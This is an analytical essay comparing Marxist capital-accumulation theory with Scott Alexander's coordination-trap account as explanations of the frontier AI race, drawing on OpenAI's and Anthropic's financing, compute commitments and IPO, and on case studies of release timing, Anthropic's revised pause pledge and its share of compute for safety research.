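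Marx and Alexander disagree about how old the trap is. Alexander thinks it is older than humanity, since rats and cancer cells can fall into it. Marx thinks that many kinds of society produce more over time, but that this growth takes the form of accumulating capital only where workers' tools and materials are someone else's capital. His counterexample is the Indian peasants of his day, who farmed their own land with tools that had never been part of a fund that someone saved out of revenue. If the participants in an AI race stopped depending on profit, a follower of Marx should therefore expect the race to change character, while a follower of Alexander would expect it to continue as long as there were several participants.

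Creditors and shareholders are almost absent from Alexander's traps. His garment maker has competitors, workers and customers, but no bank. Marx notes that an owner may need to display wealth to borrow, and Crotty makes lenders and managers central. This difference affects predictions. If Alder's lenders refuse to finance the new mill, Crotty's theory implies that the investment stops, even though Birch is still as much of a threat and the trap Alexander describes is unchanged.

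Marx and Alexander also expect different outcomes. Alexander's competitors usually end up level with each other and worse off than when they began. Marx's producers also end up level in the worked example, but over time some fail and the others buy their assets, which leaves fewer competitors. This process could end an AI race by itself, with one or two companies owning most of the chips and data centres. Those companies would then have power over everyone who needed those resources.

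In Marx's account, competition also increases productive power, a benefit that most of Alexander's examples lack. The trade in the worked example makes twice as many articles from the same hours of work. Marx thought that owners, by forcing production to grow, were creating the material basis for a higher form of society in which everyone could develop freely. He wanted to keep the productive power and change who owned it. Crotty's late work pointed the same way, towards what *The Intellectual Odyssey of James R. Crotty* (Orhangazi and Dymski, 2023) describes as "liberal socialism". Alexander looks to stronger coordination and, in the end, to superintelligence. His remedy is awkward for anyone worried about an AI race, because the labs are racing to build superintelligence, and a developer who accepted the remedy and trusted his own lab more than the others would have a reason to hurry.

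### Objections

Alexander's idea covers more cases than Marx's, which is sometimes an advantage. Two governments racing to build weapons have no prices to undercut and no profits to reinvest, so the example of the 12 articles does not apply to them. It would not apply to AI developers either if they were two state laboratories.

But readers of the essay pointed out that its broad metaphor combines problems that economists treat separately. The fish farms pollute because most of the damage falls on others, and a tax or an enforceable rule could solve that. The customers drink contaminated coffee because they lack information, and a label might be enough. Someone who explains an AI race by "Moloch" still has to identify which problem it is, what the companies are competing for and what they give up. Marx's mechanism is narrower, but it specifies the pressure (a falling price), the response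 (investment in a better method) and the penalty (bankruptcy), all of which can show up in a company's accounts.

A common objection to Marx is that his economics depends on the labour theory of value, which few economists now accept. The theory says that a good's value depends on the labour time normally needed to produce it. Marx's final price of 9 pence comes from this theory. In his example, an hour of labour adds 6 pence of value. An article that once took an hour to make now takes half an hour, so labour adds 3 pence to the 6 pence of materials.

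Producers would face this pressure even without the labour theory of value. If the price instead fell until owners earned the same return on their daily outlay as at the start, about 9%, it would settle at roughly 9.3 pence rather than 9. A producer who kept the old method would then lose about 21 pence a day rather than 24, so he would still have to switch. Crotty's explanation of over-investment doesn't require labour values either, since it uses only fixed costs and the expense of leaving an industry.

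Marx's claim that all profit comes from unpaid labour has not held up in the same way. The claim is not needed to argue that labs invest because their rivals do, but the prediction that AI will destroy profits in general, by replacing the workers who create value, depends on it.

Other critics think both writers underestimate cooperation. Alexander imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others. One reply is that someone would complain to their family, the relatives would agree not to enforce the rule on each other, and the agreement would spread to friends until the rule collapsed. Critics also note that people often cooperate in real prisoner's dilemmas, and that most interactions are repeated.

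Rival companies can also cooperate. In early 2000, PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com were fighting over online payments, and many PayPal employees were working 100-hour weeks. That March, the companies agreed to a 50–50 merger. According to PayPal's co-founder Peter Thiel, both sides feared that a financial crash would ruin them before either could win. The merger shows that rivals can escape a trap, but it also fits Crotty's theory rather well, because the companies stopped competing when they expected money to run short, and they did so by becoming one firm. Thiel was a participant, and his account may simplify what happened.

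The objection has less force against Crotty than against the worked example in *Capital*. Crotty thinks large industries can survive only if firms cooperate to some extent, by avoiding price wars and not building far more capacity than customers need. He borrows the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term "corespective competition" for this mixture of rivalry and restraint. Such restraint is easier with few firms, and it requires demand that keeps growing. When it breaks down, for instance after an aggressive newcomer enters, coerced investment takes over. The frontier AI industry has few firms and fast-growing demand, so on Crotty's criteria a truce over prices and capacity should be possible.

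Such a truce would not necessarily slow AI down. Crotty argues that corespective competition speeds up investment and innovation, because firms earn more and are more confident of keeping it. Labs that stopped undercutting each other could spend the extra profit on training larger models. They would also still want to finish first, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model that motive is enough for teams to cut their safety precautions.

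## How AI labs depend on investors and cloud companies

In Crotty's theory, investment depends on lenders as well as rivals, so anyone applying it to AI has to find out who supplies each lab's money and computing power, what the lab owes in return, and what has to happen before it gets more money. Much of this information is in contracts, which makes it better evidence than managers' statements about their motives.

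### OpenAI's path from donations to shares

When OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion. As donors, they could expect no money back. OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit arm, a "capped-profit" company controlled by its non-profit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud provider. Microsoft could therefore expect to earn money from OpenAI as a customer even if its investment never made a profit.

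Later investors wanted the cap removed. According to press reports, those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert to a more conventional company within two years. The Japanese group SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion in 2025, and could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not complete the conversion by the end of that year.

OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which may weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. It has ordinary shares and no cap on investors' returns. The non-profit kept about 26% and the right to appoint the board, and Microsoft received about 27%. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. In March 2026, OpenAI announced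 a $122 billion funding round, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports would value the company at $852 billion.

Each step raised the returns investors could hope for, and before the last step, investors made their funding conditional on it. This is good evidence that pressure from investors changed OpenAI's ownership structure, but weaker evidence that it determined how fast OpenAI moved, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the commercial boom in 2022, when investors' returns were still capped.

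### Why venture investors want rapid growth

Suppose a venture fund invests $10 million in each of ten companies and aims to triple its $100 million in seven years. Six of the companies fail, and three return only the $10 million invested in each. The tenth has to return $270 million, which requires its value to grow by about 60% a year. A company that grew by 15% a year would be a decent business, but it would return only $27 million. The fund can't tell in advance which company will succeed, so it has a reason to push all ten to grow very fast.

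Martin Kenney and John Zysman argued in *Unicorns, Cheshire Cats, and the New Dilemmas of Entrepreneurial Finance* (2019) that abundant venture money lets start-ups lose money for years in the hope of dominating a market. Established firms that must earn a profit struggle to match their prices. For *Behind the Startup* (2024), the sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky studied a start-up from the inside and found that investors' demand for growth shaped how its managers organised work. Neither study is about frontier labs, which raise far larger sums, often from companies that also supply them.

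Anthropic's funding history shows how much its value has depended on growth. The table combines the funding rounds from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* with later figures from *Anthropic IPO* (2026), a guide to the listing by the consumer-finance site Financer.

| | Value of the company | Run rate | Value per dollar of run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183bn | over $5bn | up to $37 |
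| February 2026 | $380bn | $14bn | $27 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | $21 |
| November 2026, at the offering price | about $1,500bn | $81bn | $19 |

Investors paid less for each dollar of run rate every time, so Anthropic's value rose only because its revenue grew faster than that price fell. Had the run rate stayed at February's $14 billion, Anthropic would have been worth about $260 billion at November's price per dollar, and February's investors would have lost almost a third of their money. They would probably have lost more, since they were paying partly for expected growth.

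### Suppliers that are also owners, distributors and rivals

Anthropic describes the big cloud providers in its prospectus as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). By October 2026, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more if Anthropic met certain conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion, with another $20 billion dependent on performance targets. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell rival AI models.

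Anthropic has also come to depend more on the three cloud companies for sales. A business can buy Claude through its existing cloud account. The cloud company then bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies can see its commercial terms and could favour their own models.

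In *Big AI* (2024), Fernando van der Vlist, Anne Helmond and Fabian Ferrari examined the investments, partnerships and cloud products of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They use "Big AI" to mean that AI and the largest technology companies have become interdependent. In their account, a cloud company rents out machines and also offers the models, development tools and marketplace through which other businesses use AI. A lab can therefore be legally independent and still reach many of its customers on a competitor's platform.

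In 2023, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, similarly argued that AI start-ups depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for both the computing power to train models and access to customers. The institute has also called on regulators to treat computing power as a source of market power.

The sales figures support both accounts, but Anthropic's supply arrangements have since become more complicated. Anthropic now plans to lease more capacity directly, with other companies providing the buildings and electricity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026). One aim of this strategy, which Anthropic calls Anthropic Direct, is to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. Its largest infrastructure partner in 2026 is the chipmaker Broadcom, which is not one of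 the three cloud giants. But much of the equipment is Google-designed chips produced by Broadcom, so Anthropic will still depend on Google's technology when it rents the machines from another company.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's final prospectus, dated November 18, lists its main commitments for computing capacity. The amounts are those Financer reports. The yearly figures are simple averages, except SpaceX's, which is the rate once all the capacity is running.

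| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Roughly per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $17bn |
| SpaceX's AI arm | up to $120.5bn | into 2029 | $37bn |
| Amazon | at least $110bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11bn |
| Microsoft | $47.2–49.2bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $7bn |

Published totals of Anthropic's commitments differ widely because they come from different drafts and count different things. Reuters found $518 billion in a confidential September draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026). Anthropic left the total blank in its October filing, so MarketWatch estimated it at up to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) describes that estimate as a mixture of commitments and potential spending. Anthropic then put the total at $895.4 billion on November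 2 and at about $900.9 billion in its final prospectus.

The November 2 total of $895.4 billion is the best figure to use, although Anthropic may not have to pay all of it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is subject to contractual conditions or termination rights, which leaves about $682 billion without them. The payments run until 2045. Only $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

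Anthropic's contract with SpaceX costs the most per year. Anthropic will owe about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which it expected by December 2026. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, or about 55% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. All of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost 58% of revenue that quarter, when it was not yet paying SpaceX the full amount. Revenue is growing quickly, though, and the contract would take about 46% of revenue at October's run rate.

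The SpaceX contract may also be the easiest to leave. In the September draft, when the deal was worth up to $84.5 billion, Anthropic could cancel most of it with 90 days' notice, CNA reports. By contrast, if Anthropic uses less of Google's or Amazon's capacity than it promised, it has to pay the difference. A long contract that a lab can't cancel can therefore constrain it more than a larger one that it can cancel at short notice.

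These commitments do not oblige Anthropic to train larger models. At least 66% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), and the company told investors that customers wanted more computing power than it had. If it paused training, it could use many of the same chips to serve those customers. The commitments put pressure on Anthropic to keep selling, but to keep training only to the extent that customers would otherwise leave for a rival's newer model.

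### Borrowing to rent chips

Lenders pay for some of Anthropic's chips through special purpose vehicles, which are companies created for a single transaction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, describes one such deal, in which Anthropic committed to lease chip systems for five years. A new company, AI XPV Platform, borrowed money, bought the systems and leased them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the debt. The equipment serves as collateral in case Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the financing, which lowered the interest rate, and investors provided another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support.

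A second deal, announced on October 26, is worth $63 billion, and Broadcom again guarantees part of it. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom has to make up any difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, the guarantee would cover losses up to the $29 billion mark, so Broadcom would pay $9 billion and the lenders would lose $11 billion. The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system. The rating agency Moody's said the risk to Broadcom would grow if it backed several such deals in a short time, according to Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63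 billion* (2026).

In *The Superintelligence Racket*, published in In These Times, the critical theorist Alberto Toscano points out that similar vehicles played a key role in the 2008 financial crisis, and cites a report that Anthropic uses them to keep hardware off its balance sheet. The vehicle's debt is not Anthropic's own, but Anthropic discloses the leases, and American accounting rules put a five-year lease on the tenant's balance sheet once it begins. A reader of the balance sheet could miss the leases that have not yet begun, which grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026, Hindustan Times reports.

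Another agreement with Broadcom penalizes Anthropic for slow growth. Anthropic may cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. These normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses the agreement's revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $400 million a year, and Broadcom could convert them into about $11.8 billion of shares, at the other shareholders' expense.

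The penalty is independent evidence about payoffs, which race models usually lack. It depends on Anthropic's revenue, so a lab with no rivals would face it too. This gives the capital accumulation explanation only limited support, because Anthropic may never issue the notes and could meet a revenue condition by selling more of an existing model.

### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 million of shares in Larch, the invented company from the first section, and Larch uses the money to buy $10 million of chips that cost $4 million to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 million back, reports $10 million in sales, and owns part of Larch, for the $4 million it spent making the chips. An outsider who sees only the sales could overestimate customer demand, because the chipmaker's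 own money paid for the chips.

Larch benefits too, because it gets chips it could not otherwise afford. If hospitals then pay Larch enough to buy its next chips, the arrangement works like an ordinary loan from a supplier. If they don't, the chipmaker loses a customer and the value of its shares in Larch at the same time.

In several AI deals, a supplier invests in a lab that also buys its products. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Azure services. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity expected to be worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI made large agreements with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle in 2025. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that these agreements reminded some people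 of the dot-com bubble. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at JPMorgan Chase, replied that today's companies have stronger finances and clearer ways to earn money, but that nobody yet knows how long the equipment will stay useful.

Suppliers' investments in Anthropic cover only part of what it has committed to pay them. Toscano puts Google's investment at $33 billion, about 27% of Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google. Amazon's investment of $18 billion is about 16% of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon. Most of the money will have to come from customers, lenders and other shareholders, so it is an overstatement to say that these companies are merely passing the same cash around.

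Toscano argues more broadly that the big technology companies, though rivals in some respects, are "profoundly interlocked". This matters for explaining a race because a supplier that owns shares in its customer has a particular reason to want that customer to expand. An ordinary shareholder gains from an extra data centre only if it is profitable. Amazon also earns revenue from renting it out, and its own reported profit rises when investors value Anthropic more highly. In one quarter it recorded a $12.3 billion increase, mainly from its Anthropic shares, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. Amazon could still lose more on its shares from a bad investment in capacity than it earned as a supplier.

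### Whether a lab with $130 billion is dependent

Someone could object that Anthropic is too rich to depend on anyone. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and, as Mowshowitz stresses, still held over $131 billion. It uses chips from four sources. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, and a contract limits Google's stake to 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's founders control the company.

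The November listing strengthened this objection. Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, and investors ordered almost seven times as many as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. At that price the company was worth $1.1 trillion, counting the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion, counting the 18.1 billion that would exist after employees and others received all the shares due to them. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, uses the larger figure. Other reports give $2 trillion, which is the larger share count multiplied by the first trading price, $111.50. Anthropic received far less money to spend than any of these valuations, about $79.4 billion from the public sale and $26 billion from the private one, before fees.

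According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei said on the day of the listing that the money put the company in a stronger position, and promised, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." A company has every reason to say this, but Anthropic's finances make the promise more credible than it would be from a lab about to run out of money.

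The objection counts against the idea that a particular investor can give Anthropic orders, but less against the idea that Anthropic's plans require it to keep growing. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than October's run rate of $81 billion. Amodei said early in 2026 that a lab could go bankrupt if it bought computing power for tenfold annual growth and revenue grew only fivefold.

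Anthropic now has more room for error than that remark suggests. Its cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus the money from both share sales, total about $237 billion. If revenue stayed at October's level and the five deals cost $103 billion a year, the shortfall before other expenses would be $22 billion a year, which that money could cover for ten years. Wages, fees to the cloud companies and other contracts would shorten that time considerably, but a year without growth would probably not ruin Anthropic. A large fall in revenue might ruin it, and whether a pause in development caused such a fall would depend mostly on whether its rivals paused too.

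OpenAI has less protection. It is still private, and its operating loss in the third quarter was 24 times Anthropic's, according to *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026). Pejic, who writes about technology and finance, thinks OpenAI is in a "down-round trap", able to go public only at a valuation well below the $1.25 trillion it had recently sought from private investors. A low valuation would bring in less money and make OpenAI's promises of growth harder to believe. This is one commentator's forecast, but if it is right, OpenAI's managers have a financial reason to hurry that Anthropic's do not, even though the two companies face much the same competitors.

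## How to test the two explanations, using release timing as the example

The coordination account and the capital account both predict that labs will hurry, but they differ on why a lab hurries at a particular moment and what would make it slow down. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic can help separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of money, because the two labs have similar rivals but different finances.

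### The test

1. Describe the behaviour narrowly, with an actor and a date. "Labs neglect safety" is too vague to check. "OpenAI tested GPT-4o for about a week before its launch in May 2024" is specific enough.
2. Before looking at the evidence, write down what each account predicts and what it rules out.
3. Compare companies that have the same rivals but different financing. Then do the reverse, which can mean looking at one company before and after a rival's move.
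4. Prefer documents that people wrote at the time, such as memos and contracts, to what they remembered later. Consider who the intended reader was.
5. Ask what would remain if nobody could make money from the behaviour. Researchers at a lab that ran on donations might still want to be first.

For release timing, the second step gives these predictions:

| | Coordination account | Capital account |
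|---|---|---|
| A lab hurries when | it learns that a rival is close | it needs revenue or new funding |
| A lab slows down when | its rivals slow down too, or it has a safe lead | its backers can wait longer for a return |
| Evidence against the account | the lab keeps the same pace after its rivals drop out | the lab keeps the same pace after its funding changes |

### How the test can go wrong

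A common mistake is to infer a motive from who benefits. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that after Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI might wipe out humanity, the computer scientist Wendy Hall suggested the warnings could partly be marketing ahead of the AI companies' stock listings. But AI shares fell sharply that month after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, so it isn't even clear that the warnings helped the companies.

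Dates can mislead in the same way. Anthropic raised money in September 2025 and in February, May and November 2026. Every day between the first and last of these dates was within about three months of one of them, so almost anything Anthropic did in that period happened close to a fundraising. Rivals also release models so often that nearly every release comes soon after a competitor's.

Another mistake is to count every use of money as capital accumulation. A university or an army would also have to pay for chips. Spending counts only if the lab or its backers expect to get back more than they spend, so the donations that first paid for OpenAI's research do not count.

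Either account can also become so flexible that it fits any outcome. Someone who favors capital accumulation could say that a lab releases a model to earn revenue, or delays it to reassure investors. Someone who prefers game theory could say that the lab releases because it fears its rivals, or waits because it trusts its lead. Writing down the predictions before looking at the outcome makes this harder.

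Finally, both accounts may be true. Suppose a lab can release a model now or test it for four more weeks. The model would bring in $100 million a week, so waiting costs $400 million. If a rival releases first, the lab also loses customers worth $600 million, raising the cost of waiting to $1 billion. The managers think the extra testing would save $700 million in lawsuits and lost trust, so they will wait if they have no rival and release now if they expect a rival to release first.

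In this example, having a rival changes the lab's decision from waiting to releasing, but every payoff is an amount of money. If the lab earned nothing from its models, it would lose nothing by waiting, so it would wait even with a rival. Removing either the rival or the revenue would change the decision, so neither can be singled out as the real cause of the release. A race model correctly describes the choice, and the lab's finances explain the payoffs in that model.

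### ChatGPT and GPT-4o

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that executives had told staff in mid-November to release a chatbot within two weeks. The company was working on GPT-4, but some people there worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, so it used an older model. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot.

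This is what the coordination account predicts, because OpenAI's beliefs about a rival changed in those two weeks while its funding stayed the same. OpenAI also had no plan for a large commercial launch. It offered ChatGPT free and called it a research preview, and according to Hao and Warzel, the highest guess in a staff pool was 100,000 users in the first week. Executives also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4.

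Some of these motives would remain even if no money were at stake. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI less than two years earlier, and a donor-funded lab might also dislike being beaten by former colleagues. The capital account explains later events better, because OpenAI began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, and from then on a better rival chatbot could cost it revenue. The main weakness of the evidence is that both articles rely on what people told reporters months later.

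OpenAI announced GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. That July, The Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date, and had squeezed them into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In a 2025 lawsuit, the parents of a teenager who had died alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the launch forward to beat Google.

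The reporting on the tests is better evidence that OpenAI prioritized the release date than of why it chose that date. The timing of Google's conference suggests rivalry, but an allegation in a lawsuit does not prove it. OpenAI completed a funding round that October, and a successful launch probably helped, but so would any other successful launch that year.

Internal memos from December 2025 are clearer evidence. Altman declared a "code red" after Google's new Gemini 3 model impressed users. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*, OpenAI paused its work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents so that staff could improve ChatGPT faster. OpenAI thus responded to a rival by delaying projects that could have brought in revenue.

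A simple version of the capital account, in which managers pursue whatever earns money soonest, would have predicted the opposite. A version based on Crotty's coerced investment fits better, since OpenAI gave up income to protect its position. But that version applies only when a rival threatens the firm, so its prediction here is hard to distinguish from the coordination account's.

### The prospectus and Opus 5.5

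Anthropic explained its release schedule to investors in a draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that new models drive customers' usage, and therefore revenue. Anthropic also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development."

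The Indian Express paraphrases this as a release pace "necessary to remain competitive", but the original wording is also consistent with another motive. Anthropic argues that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls a paradox. A lab that believed Anthropic's argument would want to stay at the frontier even if it made no money.

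A safety-focused lab would need to train powerful models, but it could study them privately instead of selling them. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022. It now releases models continuously, which revenue explains better than its safety mission does. A company with no competitors might also release models continuously, because a better model can attract new customers as well as keep existing ones.

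Anthropic also has reason to fear losing customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contracts. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers slow for Anthropic. He thinks this was because its models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, competition slowed Anthropic's growth shortly before it sold shares to the public.

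American law penalises companies that mislead investors in a prospectus, so a prospectus is good evidence that releases make money. It is weaker evidence of why managers choose to release models, because a company would mention revenue to people buying shares whatever its managers cared about most.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei published his essay asking for a slower pace. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month. In *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Saini and Wang describe Opus 5.5 as an attempt to keep up with Astra.

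The ten-day gap between Amodei's essay and the release of Opus 5.5 sounds worse than it is, because a company needs months to develop a model like this. The essay could have affected whether Anthropic released the model, but hardly whether it built it. According to Dagens PS, Anthropic said at the launch that it wanted to slow down models that could fully automate AI research, not the current ones. The essay also concerned a slowdown across the industry. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה* quotes Amodei as saying that his plan was meant to slow the growth of capabilities without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead in AI.

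Both accounts predict that a lab would release a model under these conditions. The coordination account explains why Amodei could sincerely want a slower industry and still approve the release, while the capital account explains why "commercial advantage" is among the things he would not give up.

OpenAI faced the same rivals, yet within days of the Opus 5.5 launch it shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety. Altman had also cited safety when he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. The timing might suggest that Anthropic released its model because it was about to sell shares, and that OpenAI could wait because it had postponed its own sale.

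OpenAI, with its larger losses, had the stronger financial reason to hurry. From that fact alone, one would have predicted that OpenAI would release and Anthropic would wait. The comparison suits the test because the companies are similar rivals with different finances, but it does not isolate the effect of finance, since the two models may also have posed different risks.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

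In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for developing more dangerous models. The company promised to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", published goals that the company grades itself on.

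Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." He argued that a pause by one lab would not make the world safer if the others kept going. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely matches the coordination account, because the company's willingness to pause now depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is.

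The same month, Anthropic raised $30 billion. Tech Trenches notes the coincidence but does not infer a cause. There is some reason for that caution, since the funding round closed on February 12, before the new policy replaced the old pledge. However, investors may have known the change was coming, and Anthropic may have been thinking of its next round.

The pledge had also survived earlier fundraising and was still in place in September 2025, when Anthropic's valuation had risen from about $4 billion to $183 billion. Outside capital alone was therefore not enough to end it, and neither was having competitors, since OpenAI and Google were rivals throughout. A third possibility is that the pledge restricted Anthropic little while its models were far from dangerous, and much more as they improved.

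Kaplan made his statement at the time of the change, which counts in its favour under the fourth step. But a company looks better blaming its competitors than its shareholders, so he had a reason to emphasise competition. His argument would still apply to a lab without shareholders, but for Anthropic a pause would also delay the new models that bring in revenue. Internal records from before the change could show how much that delay mattered.

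### Safety's share of computing power

In September 2026, Anthropic gave two figures, 6% and 12%, for the share of its research computing that went to safety during one week in July. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes safety work as including alignment (getting models to follow human intentions), interpretability (working out what happens inside them) and evaluations.

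The figures differ because they are shares of different totals. The 6% is safety's share of all the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, while the 12% is safety's share of the part used for research by AI agents. If Anthropic used 1,000 units for research that week, 300 of them for work by agents, safety would get 60 units, including 36 of the agents' 300. The remaining 24 units would be about 3% of the other 700.

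The 300 is invented, but the two percentages limit how large the real figure could be. Agents cannot have used much more than half of the research computing, because 12% of a larger amount would exceed the 60 units spent on safety in total.

Neither figure measures safety's share of all Anthropic's computing, because both exclude the computing used to serve customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a disclosure that covers a whole company, in which capabilities research uses 64% of all computing and other research uses 4%. That 4% is about 6% of the research total. A critic could therefore quote 4% and a company 12% for the same week, and both could be correct.

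Anthropic calls its figures conservative. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. The figures also leave out computing for safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for harmful use, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Safety research tends to need less computing than training a frontier model, so a small share of computing does not necessarily mean few people or little effort.

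It is also hard to decide what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects to avoid limits on capability work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds AI up. Two labs that did the same work could report very different shares of safety research if they used different definitions.

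A low share for safety work fits both explanations. A lab in a race wants to spend its computing power on getting ahead. A lab that needs to earn a return may also favour work with a clearer payoff. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are uncertain and that safety competes with other work for money, computing power and skilled staff.

One way to distinguish the two explanations is to ask where more computing for safety would come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take it from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from serving customers does not delay new capabilities. In one version of the model, giving safety much of the customers' share early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That result is within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also slows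 capability research.

These probabilities depend on Gan's assumptions, but the distinction is useful. If a lab refused to take computing power from capability research, fear of falling behind would be enough to explain it. If it also refused to take any from customers, revenue would be the more direct explanation. The test is imperfect because a lab afraid of falling behind might also protect its customers' computing power, since lost revenue leaves less money for future chips and unhappy customers may go to a rival.

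One week of data from one company cannot show which explanation is right, but later figures could test a prediction Anthropic makes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company expects its numbers to change if the labs coordinate on a slower pace. If the labs did so and safety's share stayed the same, the coordination explanation would lose support. If the share rose after one lab obtained more patient funding, with no change among its rivals, the capital explanation would gain some support.

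### Which details each account gets right

The coordination account explains release timing better. OpenAI hurried the release of ChatGPT after hearing about Anthropic, and reorganised its work after Google released Gemini 3. The coordination account also explains why Anthropic made its willingness to pause depend on its lead. No document from these episodes shows an investor asking for an earlier release.

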